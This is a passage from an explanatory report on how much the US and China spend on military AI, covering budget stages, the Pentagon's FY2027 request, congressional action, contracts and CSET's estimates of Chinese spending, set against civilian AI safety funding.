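# Government spending on military AI compared with funding for civilian AI safety research

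## What counts as defence AI spending, and what counts as AI safety funding?

Military artificial intelligence is software that armed forces use for work that would otherwise need human judgement, such as picking out vehicles in drone footage, steering pilotless aircraft and drafting staff papers. AI safety research studies how AI systems might cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Taxpayers fund military AI through defence budgets. AI safety research gets smaller sums from a few public institutes, some philanthropic foundations and AI companies.

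The published figures are hard to compare. In April 2026 the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War) asked Congress for $102.5 billion for "Next Generation Technology and Autonomy", the heading used in its *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026). The sum is only a request, part of it covers several years, and it would pay for leased depots and drone interceptors as well as AI. A typical figure for AI safety comes from Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, a call for work on AI governance from the field's largest philanthropic funder, with grants that are usually $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years.

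### From request to payment

The US budget runs on fiscal years (FY) that start on 1 October and are named for the year in which they end, so FY2027 began in October 2026. The president first submits a request, and Congress then normally passes two kinds of law. An authorisation act establishes or continues programmes and sets their conditions. For defence, this is the yearly National Defense Authorization Act, which provides no money and only "implies a level of funding", according to *Tracking FY 2027 Defense Appropriations, Reconciliation, and the Supplemental Request* (2026) from CSIS, a Washington think tank. An appropriation act provides the legal authority to commit money.

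Two stages follow, both defined in the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) guide to budget terms. An agency incurs an obligation when it makes a binding commitment, such as signing a contract, and makes an outlay when it pays. According to the White House's *Budget Concepts* (2026), Congress votes on the authority that leads to outlays rather than on the outlays themselves.

Suppose Congress appropriates $100 million for drones in FY2027. The Pentagon might sign contracts for $80 million that year and $20 million the next, and pay the manufacturer as the drones arrive, up to 2029. Drone spending in FY2027 could then correctly be reported as $100 million, $80 million or almost nothing.

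Published figures vary widely with what they count. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that US agencies obligated $810 million in 2024 through AI-related contracts and "other transaction agreements" (deals outside the ordinary procurement rules). The Pentagon accounted for 74% of that, or about $600 million. The Pentagon's FY2027 request is some 170 times larger. Rapid growth explains part of the gap, but the 2024 figure also counts only signed deals labelled as AI, while the request counts everything the department wants to fund. The report's European figures are less precise still, because many of the underlying contracts state a maximum that governments may never spend.

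Totals also differ in how many years they cover. The Pentagon's overview describes its $53.6 billion drone programme as a "multi-year investment" but lists the whole sum in a column headed FY 2027. If the money were spread evenly over five years, it would come to about $10.7 billion a year. Similarly, a grant of $2 million a year for two years can appear in a database as a single $4 million entry.

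The last distinction is between discretionary money, which comes from the yearly appropriation acts, and mandatory money, which comes from other laws. Almost all US defence spending has traditionally been discretionary. For FY2027 the Pentagon asked for $1.1 trillion in discretionary money and $350 billion in mandatory money. It hoped to get the mandatory money through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. Congress had used reconciliation in July 2025 to pass a defence package of about $157 billion by CSIS's count, which the Pentagon may obligate at any time from FY2025 to FY2029. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026), the department's acting comptroller said it asked for mandatory money again because the increases were "one-time" and because the money would leave more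 freedom over when to sign contracts.

Most of the drone and AI money is in the mandatory part of the request. The clearest case is the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), the Pentagon body that is to run most of the drone effort. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) put the plan at nearly $55 billion. By August, the House and Senate budget resolutions had room for only $60 billion of mandatory money for all of defence. Senate appropriators later moved nearly $69 billion of the mandatory request into their yearly bill, and the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* shows $3 billion of additional money there for DAWG. That bill is not law either. Hadley's *Congress Passes Short-Term Funding, Putting DOD's $1.5T Budget on Hold* (2026) reported that the Pentagon would begin FY2027 on a stopgap act that froze spending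 levels until 11 December. Under such an act, the Pentagon cannot start new programmes unless Congress writes in an exception. The $55 billion is therefore a request, not a measure of US spending on military drones.

### Narrow and broad scopes

Defence AI spending, narrowly defined, is public money for the software, data, computing power and research behind military AI. A broader definition adds the drones and weapons that use it. Press reports usually follow the broader definition, often without saying so. For example, Defense One's *Defense Department budget request goes hard on AI, autonomy* (2025) describes an FY2026 request that grouped undersea drones, drone swarms and uncrewed "wingmen" for fighter jets with basic AI research.

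The Pentagon's definition of AI leaves unclear what counts as defence AI spending. Its 2018 strategy defined AI as "the ability of machines to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence", which could include a good deal of ordinary software. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found in *Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that the department's inventory of AI projects left out classified work. The department adopted a common vocabulary only in September 2023.

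The most careful outside count of Pentagon AI spending gives totals that depend heavily on the method. Konaev, Chahal and colleagues (2020), in *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI*, searched the Pentagon's FY2020 research budget books for keywords. The books divide large programmes into projects, and projects into components. Counting only the components whose descriptions matched an AI keyword gives about $5.9 billion for FY2018 to FY2020. Counting whole programmes that matched also gives about $5.9 billion, but only by coincidence. In advanced research, the category closest to field use, the component count was $1.3 billion and the programme count $0.2 billion. Their maximum estimate, which adds matching projects and components inside other programmes, is about $11.6 billion.

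Keyword counts can overstate or understate AI spending. One Air Force programme for university research, worth $1.15 billion over seven years, counted as AI because its description mentions AI among many other topics, although none of its six components counted as AI. Other programmes fund AI work under unrelated names. Konaev and colleagues also warn that managers may add fashionable words to their descriptions, and they advise readers to treat the totals more as a sign of priorities than as sums of money. That advice seems right for any keyword count, including newer ones.

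AI safety funding also has a narrow and a broad sense. The narrow sense covers technical research on keeping advanced AI under control, such as finding out whether a model conceals what it is doing or training it to accept correction. The broad sense adds governance, protection against misuse, the security of AI systems, and training people to work in all of these areas. Coefficient Giving's governance call mostly fits the broad sense because it offers money for policy, law and mentoring programmes. AI safety funding is civilian when it does not come from a defence ministry or an armed force.

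The total for AI safety funding also depends on how it is counted. For funders that also support other causes, the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a list that the grant-making platform Manifund last updated on 1 November 2026, includes only their AI safety funding. It warns that some money may appear twice, because one funder's grant can become part of another's budget. For example, Coefficient Giving donates to BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses and is also on the list. Adding up the rows therefore overstates the total when funders pass money on in this way (regranting).

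### Five test cases

The table lists the five items that are hard to classify, which account for a good share of the disagreement between published estimates. Each broad scope includes everything in the matching narrow one.

| Item | Defence AI spending | AI safety funding |
|---|---|---|
| Attack drone with automatic target tracking | Broad only | No |
| Chatbot for defence staff | Narrow | No |
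| Military data centre for AI | Narrow | No |
| Defence grant on fooling image classifiers | Narrow | Broad at most, and never civilian |
| Philanthropic grant against AI-aided bioweapons | No | Broad only |

Konaev and colleagues cite a distinction from the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body, between automated systems, which follow fixed rules, and autonomous ones, which choose between courses of action. A drone that follows a target picked by a human operator is close to automated, and some analysts would leave it out of defence AI spending. Those who include it must decide how much of its price to count, since most of the money pays for the airframe, motor, battery and explosive. The Pentagon's $53.6 billion drone request consists of $4.5 billion for the software and interfaces that let drones work together, $16.9 billion for purchases, $14.4 billion for defence against hostile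 drones, $13.5 billion for logistics and $4.3 billion for people and training. Counting the whole request gives a figure about twelve times as large as counting only the software and interfaces.

A staff chatbot is clearly AI, but spending on it is hard to find. A licence for a commercial product may never appear in the research budgets that keyword studies search, and when a supplier adds a chatbot to office software the department already rents, it may have no separate price. In a GAO review, officials from five agencies, including the Pentagon, described pricing and overall cost as a key difficulty in buying AI. Staff chatbots are therefore more likely to be missing from a total than counted twice.

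The narrow scope includes computing power, so a single data-centre request can outweigh everything else in it. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* reported a $29.5 billion request for secure buildings, AI chips and supercomputers. A Pentagon official told the outlet that the new infrastructure would support AI across the entire federal government, so an analyst could reasonably call part of it civilian. The simplest rule is to classify the money by who pays and count the full sum as defence spending, with a note that the figure is an upper limit on military use. Military construction has its own spending bill, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, so a tally drawn from the main defence bill could include a centre's chips but omit its buildings.

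Small, deliberate changes to a picture can make an image classifier mistake one object for another. Research on this problem helps an army harden its own target recognition and confuse an enemy's. If a defence ministry funds the research, the grant is defence AI spending in the narrow sense. Whether it is also AI safety funding depends on what counts as serious harm and whose harm it is. A weapon that fires on an ambulance because someone put a sticker on the vehicle is surely a serious failure of an AI system, and militaries fund work on such failures under the name of AI assurance. But the narrow safety scope is limited to advanced AI, which doesn't include this kind of classifier, so the grant fits the broad scope at most. It should be counted on only one side of a ratio. A comparison with civilian AI safety funding avoids double counting because it excludes grants from defence ministries.

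A funder worried that AI could help someone make a pathogen might pay researchers to test how much help a chatbot gives. That is misuse research, which falls within the broad scope of AI safety. The funder might also pay for better protective masks, which would reduce the same danger without involving an AI system, so the case for calling that grant AI safety is weak. Screening orders for synthetic DNA falls somewhere between the two. Funders' own labels don't help much, because the same grant could be listed under AI or biosecurity. Coefficient Giving has about a dozen cause areas, and a version of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* on the forum LessWrong gives only an estimate that about 30 of Coefficient Giving's 70 grant-making staff work on AI safety.

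### Equipment and salaries

Defence AI spending and AI safety funding pay for different things, even when their budget stages and scopes match. The Pentagon's FY2027 request included $413.1 billion for procurement, meaning finished equipment, and $343.7 billion for research, development, testing and evaluation, according to the Congressional Research Service. The research category is broad, and the Pentagon's overview shows that it includes $24.3 billion for expanding the supply of critical minerals. Within the drone and AI request, the largest sums would go to aircraft, interceptors, depots and computing centres.

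Coefficient Giving's governance call, by contrast, offers money for research, mentoring and the general costs of running organisations, and most of that presumably goes on salaries. Technical safety work also needs computing time, sometimes a lot of it, and the price of defence software includes the wages of many engineers. The contrast is therefore not absolute, but it affects how quickly money can produce results. A manufacturer with a large enough contract can add a production line, whereas a research field has to find and train people before it can usefully absorb a similar jump in funding. The Pentagon can also keep using a data centre for years after paying the builders, while a research group whose grant runs out may have to let its staff go within months.

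## How much does the United States spend on military AI?

The Pentagon publishes its budget requests for AI but not a running account of what it spends. Its headline requests rose from under $1 billion for FY2020 to $102.5 billion for FY2027, partly because the categories changed to include more things. Congress has granted far less than the latest request, and on 5 December 2026 the Pentagon still had no full-year budget for FY2027.

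### Requests up to FY2026

The Pentagon's unclassified investment in AI was a little over $600 million in FY2016. For FY2020 the department requested $927 million, including money for Project Maven, which finds objects in drone video, and for the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, its AI office at the time. It separately requested $3.7 billion for uncrewed and autonomous systems. The table gives the headline request for selected years since then.

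| Fiscal year | Headline request | What the heading covered |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $0.93 billion | AI |
| 2021 | $0.84 billion | AI, with $1.7 billion for autonomy listed separately |
| 2022 | $0.87 billion | AI |
| 2024 | $1.8 billion | AI |
| 2025 | $1.8 billion | AI |
| 2026 | $13.4 billion | Autonomy and AI together |
| 2027 | $102.5 billion | Drones, defence against drones, AI and computing centres (mandatory money only) |

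Even the early figures depended on which budget categories were counted. For FY2021, AI and autonomy together came to about $2.5 billion, three times the figure for AI alone. The keyword count by Konaev and colleagues averages about $2 billion a year for FY2018 to FY2020, roughly double the department's own headline AI figure for FY2020.

The change of heading matters most in FY2026, when $0.2 billion of the $13.4 billion was for AI and automation technology. According to the breakdown Pentagon officials gave when they presented the budget in June 2025, the rest was $9.4 billion for aerial drones, $1.7 billion for uncrewed surface vessels, about $0.7 billion for underwater vehicles, $0.2 billion for ground vehicles, and $1.2 billion for software that connects machines across land, sea and air.

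In the narrow scope, the FY2026 request was about $1.4 billion, a tenth of the headline figure and less than the $1.8 billion the Pentagon had requested for AI a year earlier. The department did not necessarily cut its AI work, since some programmes in the older figure probably fell outside the new heading. Drones account for almost all of the sevenfold increase in the headline figure between the two years.

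### What Congress enacted before FY2027

Congress grants money by account and programme, not by technology, so no enacted figure corresponds to the $13.4 billion. Sources also differ on the defence total for that year. The Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of the final law, *Defense Appropriations Act, 2026*, gives $838.7 billion in base discretionary money. Al-Monitor's *US defense chief presses for massive Pentagon spending boost* (2026) reports that Congress approved $901 billion for 2026. The larger total probably includes money from other spending bills. Neither total separates out AI.

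The reconciliation law of July 2025 is more useful because it states many of its purposes. It gave $450 million for applying autonomy and AI to naval shipbuilding, $250 million for expanding AI work at Cyber Command, which defends military networks and conducts hacking operations, and $145 million for developing AI for one-way attack drones and naval systems. These total $845 million, which the Pentagon may commit over several years. Another $1.4 billion for expanding the small-drone industry counts only in the broad scope.

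The Pentagon can also take a long time to put enacted money under contract. The Senate Appropriations Committee complained that the department had obligated only half of the 2025 law's funds almost a year after Congress passed it. The law provided about $157 billion, so roughly $78 billion was not yet under contract. CSIS reported that Democratic senators used the backlog to argue against giving the department more money.

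Adding up the costs of individual projects would be another way to reach a total, but the Pentagon's list of AI projects is incomplete. GAO reported in 2022 that the inventory contained 685 projects as of April 2021. It left out classified projects and those funded from operation and maintenance, the account that pays for running costs such as contracted services. GAO recommended a plan with milestones for finishing the inventory. The omission of operation and maintenance projects has since become more serious, because that account makes up $12.3 billion of the FY2027 computing request, which an inventory built by the old rules would miss.

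### Inside the $102.5 billion request

The FY2027 request for next-generation technology and autonomy consists of funding for drones, AI computing, classified AI work and a set of priority projects. The table divides the drone funding further, using Department of War figures, and shows which scope each item fits.

| Item | Billions of dollars | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Drone purchases | 16.9 | Broad |
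| Defence against hostile drones | 14.4 | Broad |
| Logistics for drones | 13.5 | Broad |
| Personnel and training | 4.3 | Broad |
| Software that lets machines work together | 4.5 | Narrow |
| Government AI computing | 46.0 | Narrow |
| Classified "AI-Enabled Deterrence" | 2.4 | Narrow, going by its title |
| Priority AI projects | 0.5 | Narrow |
| **Total** | **102.5** | **Narrow items: 53.4** |

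The narrow scope cuts the total roughly in half. Computing, which covers chips, buildings and the cost of running them, makes up 86% of what is left. Without it, the narrow request is $7.4 billion, about 7% of the headline total. This figure is easier to compare with FY2026, when the autonomy heading had no computing programme of this kind. Excluding computing, the narrow request grew about fivefold in one year, from $1.4 billion to $7.4 billion, while the headline total grew almost eightfold.

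Some of the broad items are also questionable as AI spending. The logistics money would pay for leased sites, thousands of modular containers and commercial shipping to move drones around. The counter-drone money would pay for fixed defences, mobile units and large numbers of interceptors to extend protection to more than 250 sites. Some of this equipment will use AI to track targets, but an army facing cheap drones would need depots and interceptors even without AI. Leaving out both items reduces the request to $74.6 billion.

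The heading also leaves out some autonomous systems. One medium uncrewed surface vessel, at $50 million, is listed under maritime spending, and autonomous weapons appear in the munitions section without a separate price. The $102.5 billion includes only mandatory funding, so it excludes drones and AI that the Army, Navy and Air Force want to buy through the ordinary budget. None of the eight items is for AI assurance, although the software money would cover some testing.

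#### One budget line for $53.6 billion

The Department of War put the entire drone sum on a single line in the research budget, under the name of the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG). The line belongs to a category for advanced components and prototypes, but its largest item is the purchase of finished drones, followed by counter-drone defences and logistics.

The choice of account affects any comparison that relies on budget categories. The DAWG line makes up more than half of the $100.5 billion in defence-wide mandatory research money. An analyst who counted everything under "research, development, test and evaluation" as research could report a huge increase in military AI research, when most of the increase would be for equipment and depots. Konaev and colleagues searched the same budget title, so their method would probably count the whole line.

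The arrangement also makes the money hard to follow. CSIS calculated that about 70% of the $350 billion mandatory request would go to defence-wide accounts, many of which the Office of the Secretary of Defense manages. The public justification documents give little detail about what these accounts would fund. CSIS concluded that this gives the office considerable flexibility and limits congressional oversight. The public description of the drone spending consists of five headings with a paragraph on each.

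#### The $46 billion for computing

The Pentagon called this item "Sovereign AI Infrastructure". It says it now buys clusters of graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that train and run most AI models) piecemeal, which wastes money and leaves the clusters disconnected. It wants shared, government-owned computing, with a central site for training models, regional centres near the military's combatant commands, and small containerised units for forces in the field. The description also allows for sites that contractors own and operate, so some of the money might not buy government property.

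The request consists of three budget lines. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the Pentagon's networks, would get $12.3 billion for operation and maintenance and $4.2 billion for equipment. The remaining $29.5 billion would pay for secure buildings, AI chips and supercomputers through an equipment line under the Office of the Secretary of Defense.

None of the $46 billion appears under military construction, even though the equipment line is supposed to pay for buildings. The defence-wide construction account in the mandatory request is $407 million, all for missile-defence work, mainly a radar. A tally based on construction budgets would therefore include no AI data centres from this request.

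The $46 billion is hard to turn into a yearly figure because the request covers several years of a build-up whose full schedule is not public, and computing centres cost money to run long after they are built. Spread evenly over five years, like the drone money in section one, it would be about $9.2 billion a year, which is still about five times the Pentagon's entire AI request for FY2025.

#### The smaller items

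The $500 million for priority projects is the easiest part of the request to classify and the closest to what most people would call AI software. It makes up about half a percent of the $102.5 billion and would pay for AI that automates the department's own processes in cyber operations, intelligence reporting, manufacturing and maintenance. The Pentagon calls the projects "Pace Setting Projects" and presents them partly as a way to show how fast it can adopt AI.

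The $2.4 billion for AI-Enabled Deterrence is public, along with a one-sentence explanation that it is meant to "accelerate disruptive capabilities". The money is listed under a research line called Multi-Domain Joint Operations, so a search for "AI" in the names of research lines would miss it.

### What Congress did with the request

The $102.5 billion depended entirely on a reconciliation bill. In June 2026, *‘A terrible risk’* (Novelly, 2026) reported that Senate appropriators thought another defence reconciliation bill unlikely. In July the House adopted a $95 billion budget resolution, which must come before such a bill, by two votes (Mesa, 2026, *Trump pushes $350B military bill, says Democrats will "block and resist"*). The Senate did not vote on a resolution before the November midterm elections.

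The resolution's $60 billion for defence would have left little for AI even if a bill had followed. If Congress had cut every part of the $350 billion request in the same proportion, technology and autonomy would have received about $17.6 billion. An equal cut was unlikely, because the war with Iran had run down stocks of interceptors and missiles. The reconciliation request included $10.9 billion for Patriot interceptors and $10.5 billion for THAAD interceptors (Defense One, 2026). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Where Things Stand with the Pentagon’s $350 Billion Reconciliation Request* described a choice between high-end weapons and low-cost drones if the bill failed.

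After the midterms, Republicans had until January to act before Democrats took over the House. On 12 November, Trump urged the Senate to move the full $350 billion immediately. A week later, House Republicans told Santaliz (2026), in *Republicans lost hope in Reconciliation 3.0*, that the package had no chance of passing without spending cuts. Senate majority leader John Thune still described reconciliation as an option but wanted to explore a deal with Democrats first. CBS News' *Thune says it's still an "open question" whether Senate GOP can pass* the package reported his doubts about whether his own party had the votes.

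#### The House and Senate bills

The ordinary defence bills are a second route, and appropriators in both chambers used them for a small part of the drone plan. The House Appropriations Committee's *Committee Approves FY27 Defense Appropriations Act* shows that the bill the committee approved in June included $1 billion for DAWG and $1.4 billion for Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which coordinates defence against small drones. The bill's total was in line with the Pentagon's discretionary request and left out the reconciliation items.

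The $1 billion is probably the part of the DAWG plan that the Pentagon requested as discretionary money, since Breaking Defense put the whole plan at nearly $55 billion, about $1 billion more than the mandatory drone request. If so, House appropriators approved the discretionary part and left the other 98% to a separate bill, which never materialized.

The Senate Appropriations Committee went further in its November bill, which has $6.2 billion for drone and counter-drone systems, including an additional $3 billion for DAWG and an additional $2 billion for the task force. The committee said it wanted to build more of the drone effort into the regular yearly budget and that it had spread the money across the military services, whereas the Pentagon had asked for a single budget line under central control.

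The Senate figure is about 12% of the $53.6 billion request, and the two cover similar ground, including defence against drones. DAWG's share is smaller. The group would get about $4 billion of its $55 billion plan if the additional $3 billion comes on top of the roughly $1 billion in the discretionary request. That is still a large sum for a body whose work is new, and the Pentagon could more plausibly sign contracts for $4 billion than for $55 billion within a year or two.

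The senators also objected to relying on one-time funding. They argued in their explanatory statement that it will not persuade companies to invest in new production lines, and that steady yearly increases would do more than "one-time infusions of cash alone". They were writing mainly about munitions, but the argument fits drones at least as well, because a manufacturer that expands to fill a $16.9 billion order needs some reason to expect another.

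#### The computing request

Funding for computing has fared worse than funding for drones. The House bill leaves out the reconciliation request, which contained all $46 billion for computing. The Senate bill converts nearly $69 billion of mandatory items into discretionary funding, and those items could in principle include some computing.

The Senate bill cannot fund the computing plan in full, and at best it funds a small part. The Senate Appropriations Committee lists $40.6 billion for multiyear munitions contracts, $9.4 billion for the Golden Dome missile-defence programme, $5.7 billion for F-35 fighters and $3 billion for DAWG. These items, which the Pentagon had mainly placed in its mandatory request, total $58.7 billion. That leaves about $10 billion for everything else the committee moved, including the counter-drone money.

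A third possible source was the White House's June request for extra money, mostly for the war with Iran. According to CSIS, it included almost $12 billion for a group of items that included drones, satellite networks and advanced computing. CSIS thought Congress was unlikely to approve the request in that form, and Republicans tried to move most of it into the same stalled reconciliation effort.

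#### Where the bills stood in early December

Neither defence bill had become law by 5 December 2026, and the Senate text was not final. *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026), dated 15 November, is marked as a draft for the committee's use "in preparation for markup", the session at which members amend and vote on a bill. The committee released it the next day with four other spending bills (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026).

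Most of the talk in Congress was about another stopgap. Senator Mike Rounds, who sits on the Appropriations Committee, told reporters in November that he expected one lasting until February or March (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). By 3 December Thune had begun the procedure for passing a stopgap together with the annual defence authorisation act. *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) described a possible deal that would add money to replace munitions and limit offensive operations against Iran. The full-year defence total was still unsettled. Todd Harrison, a budget analyst at the American Enterprise Institute, put the chance that Congress would approve the $1.15 trillion discretionary request at "zero".

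Al-Monitor reported that Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth was still asking for the full $1.5 trillion on 5 December. He called it "a bare minimum" and named drones and artificial intelligence among the reasons.

A stopgap is particularly disruptive for a programme like DAWG. It does not extend programmes that Congress funded through reconciliation, and without an exception it bars both new programmes and increases in production rates, which are the main point of the drone plan. Until Congress passes a full-year law, the department can work only from last year's ordinary funding and whatever remains of the 2025 reconciliation money. Such delays are normal, and CSIS found that the Pentagon had begun 21 of the 27 fiscal years since 2000 under a stopgap or a shutdown. However, it is unusual for the Pentagon to have placed so much of its AI plan outside the yearly budget.

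### Signed contracts

Contracts are closer to actual spending than budget requests are, but they include only part of it. The Defense Department requested $1.8 billion for AI in FY2024, three times the total the AI Index found in the department's 2024 contracts. The three-month difference between the fiscal and calendar years explains little of the gap. Much of the rest probably went to military laboratories, the department's own staff and contracts whose descriptions do not mention AI.

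The best-known AI contracts date from 2025. In June, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, the successor to the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, signed an agreement with OpenAI for up to $200 million. In July, it signed agreements with Anthropic, Google and xAI for up to $200 million each. The companies were to build prototypes of AI tools for military and administrative tasks. Anthropic's work for the department later led to a dispute over the limits the company set on military use.

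The four ceilings are maximums, but news reports often add them together and describe the total, $800 million, as spending. When the department signed with OpenAI, it obligated about $2 million, or 1% of that contract's ceiling. It may eventually have paid much more, but the announcement alone supports only the smaller number.

The Army's agreement with Palantir, a data-analysis software company, is also hard to count. In August 2025 the Army set a ceiling of $10 billion over ten years and folded 75 existing contracts into the agreement. Spread evenly, the maximum would be $1 billion a year, more than the AI Index found for the entire Defense Department in 2024. But some of that money replaces what the Army was already paying, so adding the agreement to earlier contracts would count it twice. Much of the software also organises data rather than making judgements, and analysts would disagree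 about how much of it is AI. The Pentagon has separately raised the ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029.

At the other extreme, some deals cost the government almost nothing. In August 2025 OpenAI offered ChatGPT to US federal agencies for $1 per agency for a year, and Google soon offered its Gemini models for 47 cents. Companies accept such terms to win future customers. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a website that gave its roughly three million staff access to Gemini. A total based on contract values can include almost nothing for services like these, even when people across the department use them every day. Requests for computing centres and drones will tend to make up far more of any total, though the cheap services may do more to spread AI through military work.

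### Classified spending

The Pentagon sometimes publishes an amount but keeps its purpose secret, as with the $2.4 billion for AI-Enabled Deterrence. The $53.6 billion drone programme also has a classified annex. Outside analysts can include such sums in a total, but they cannot check whether the sums belong there or which scope they fit. For example, a classified drone component would raise the narrow figure if it were mainly software, but not if it were mainly airframes.

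In other cases the amount is hidden. The Senate's defence bill pays for the intelligence agencies as well as the Pentagon, and the government publishes only overall totals for intelligence spending. Sorting satellite images and intercepted messages is among the most obvious military uses of AI, so the missing share could be large. Neither GAO's count of Pentagon projects nor the AI Index's contract data covers most of it.

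Budget requests overstate actual spending, sometimes by a factor of ten or more, and published spending records leave out secret programmes. Outsiders have no sound way to estimate the secret spending, and a guess expressed as a percentage of the intelligence budget would mostly reflect the guesser's assumptions.

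## How much does China spend on military AI, and how can outsiders tell?

China publishes no figure for military AI, so every number is an outside estimate. The best-documented estimates, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, suggest that China spent between several hundred million and a few billion dollars a year around 2020. Konaev and colleagues, also at CSET, could search the Pentagon's budget books, but China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), publish nothing comparable.

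### A budget without an AI line

In March 2026 the Chinese government proposed a defence budget of 1.91 trillion yuan (about $277 billion) for the year. China Daily's *China proposes 7% increase in defense budget for 2026* reported that the rise would be the smallest since 2021. Arab News' *China raises defense budget by 7 percent for 2026* (2026) put the budget at about a third of the US military budget, while The Standard's *China boosts defence spending 7pc in drive to modernise by 2035* put it at about a quarter, presumably because they used different US totals. The Standard also reported that China does not break down its defence budget. The last detailed breakdown, from 2017, showed 41% going to equipment.

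Outside estimates of China's total military spending are higher than its official budget. *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021) compares the official 2021 budget of $209 billion with an estimate of $252 billion for 2020 from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). It also quotes the Pentagon's 2020 report on the Chinese military, which said the published budget "omits several major categories of expenditures". Those categories probably include some weapons research. The Ministry of Finance reports science and technology spending under a separate heading, and in 2018 it left 37% of that money unexplained.

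### An estimate from the science budget

In *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*, Acharya and Arnold (2019) estimated how much China's defence agencies spent on AI research in 2018. They started with the unexplained money, which came to 308.8 billion yuan ($44.8 billion), and assumed that all of it was military. They thought this highly unlikely, but it gave them an upper limit. An earlier study of 2011 spending had found that close to 60% of such money went on research and development, so they counted only that share, about 185 billion yuan ($27 billion).

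The researchers had no data on the share of military research that concerns AI, so they based an estimate on civilian science. For basic research, they searched the grants of China's main science foundation for AI terms, and 3.1% of the money matched. For applied research, they read calls for proposals from a set of national programmes. Of the 594 sub-projects described, 22 met a strict standard, such as an explicit mention of AI or neural networks, and 85 met a looser one that included robotics and "smart" systems. The calls gave no budgets for individual sub-projects, so the researchers assumed that each programme divided its money equally among them, and calculated that 3% to 10% went to AI. They widened this range to 1% to 10% for the military, which put spending on military AI research at 1.8 to 19 billion yuan, or $0.3 to $2.7 billion.

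Acharya and Arnold attached "very low certainty" to these figures and asked readers to take only the order of magnitude from them. The $0.3 billion is 1% of the same 185 billion yuan, so it still assumes that all the unexplained money was military and isn't a minimum. If only half was, the range drops to between $0.13 billion and $1.3 billion. The borrowed share could also be too low, since the PLA may put more of its research money into AI than civilian agencies do.

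Acharya and Arnold's estimate is more useful for checking inflated claims. In 2018 the US Air Force general VeraLinn Jamieson said that total spending on AI systems in China would reach at least $70 billion by 2020. She did not explain how she got the figure or say that the money was public, but commentators compared it with the roughly $4 billion the Pentagon planned to spend on AI research. Acharya and Arnold estimated that China's public spending on all AI research in 2018, civilian and military, was no more than about $8.4 billion.

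### Counting contracts

Fedasiuk and colleagues used procurement notices instead. PLA units and state-owned defence companies post notices when they want to buy something and when they award a contract. A call for bids shows demand, much as a budget request does, and an award notice is the nearest Chinese equivalent of a US obligation. CSET collected 66,207 notices from April to November 2020, of which 21,086 announced equipment contracts. Details of 18,354 of these contracts were public, and the researchers searched their titles for 14 keywords, including "intelligent", "unmanned" and "learning". They found 523 matches and removed 180 by hand, such as military education contracts that matched "learning". The remaining 343 were 1.9% of the contracts with public details.

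Only 205 of the notices gave a price, and those purchases were small, averaging $240,000 with a maximum of $3 million. Fedasiuk and colleagues based their total on the defence budget instead of adding up the prices. They took 41% of the 2021 budget, about $86 billion, as equipment spending and multiplied it by 1.9%, which gives $1.6 billion a year. They called this a floor because it leaves out most research and because the most expensive AI projects are probably classified.

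The $1.6 billion floor is weaker than it sounds because it applies 1.9%, a share of contracts, to $86 billion of spending. The sampled contracts range from toilet seats and ball bearings to complete combat drones, while much of the $86 billion presumably goes on ships, aircraft and missiles that never appear in public notices. If AI takes a smaller share of those purchases, $1.6 billion is too high. Multiplying the 343 AI contracts in the same notices by the average contract price gives $82 million over eight months, or about $123 million a year, a thirteenth of the published estimate.

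Even with the published method, the total depends on which contracts count as AI. In the table, the $86 billion stays fixed and only the AI share changes.

| Contracts counted as AI | Share of contracts | Yearly total |
|---|---|---|
| CSET's list without autonomous vehicles | 1.2% | $1.0 billion |
| CSET's full list | 1.9% | $1.6 billion |
| All keyword matches, before the check by hand | 2.8% | $2.5 billion |
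| CSET's list, for the five service branches only | 5.0% | $4.3 billion |

Leaving out vehicles brings the count closer to the narrow scope of defence AI spending, though some of the vehicle contracts were for navigation software, which the narrow scope would include. The last row is also a reasonable measure, because the service branches buy the equipment that troops use. State-owned companies, research institutes and regional commands awarded about four-fifths of the public contracts. When a defence company buys parts for a product it will later sell to the PLA, the same money may pass through two contracts.

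Applying the old shares to the 2026 defence budget would give $2.2 billion. That accounts for growth in the whole budget but not for any increase in AI's importance to the PLA since 2020.

### From newer contracts to a yearly total

McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, assembled a larger set of 2,857 AI-related award notices from January 2023 to December 2024. They identified the notices with keyword searches and a language model, and a person decided the cases where the two disagreed. They counted software, hardware that may carry AI, and data collection, but not medical systems. The 2,090 notices that listed a price total $535.5 million. The researchers warn that the set contains no classified documents and is missing a batch of notices from early 2023.

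They did not estimate the PLA's total AI spending, but we can make a rough estimate from their numbers. The priced notices from May to December 2024 came to $183.2 million, or $275 million a year at that rate. About a quarter of all notices had no price. If those contracts cost as much on average as the others, the yearly figure rises to $376 million.

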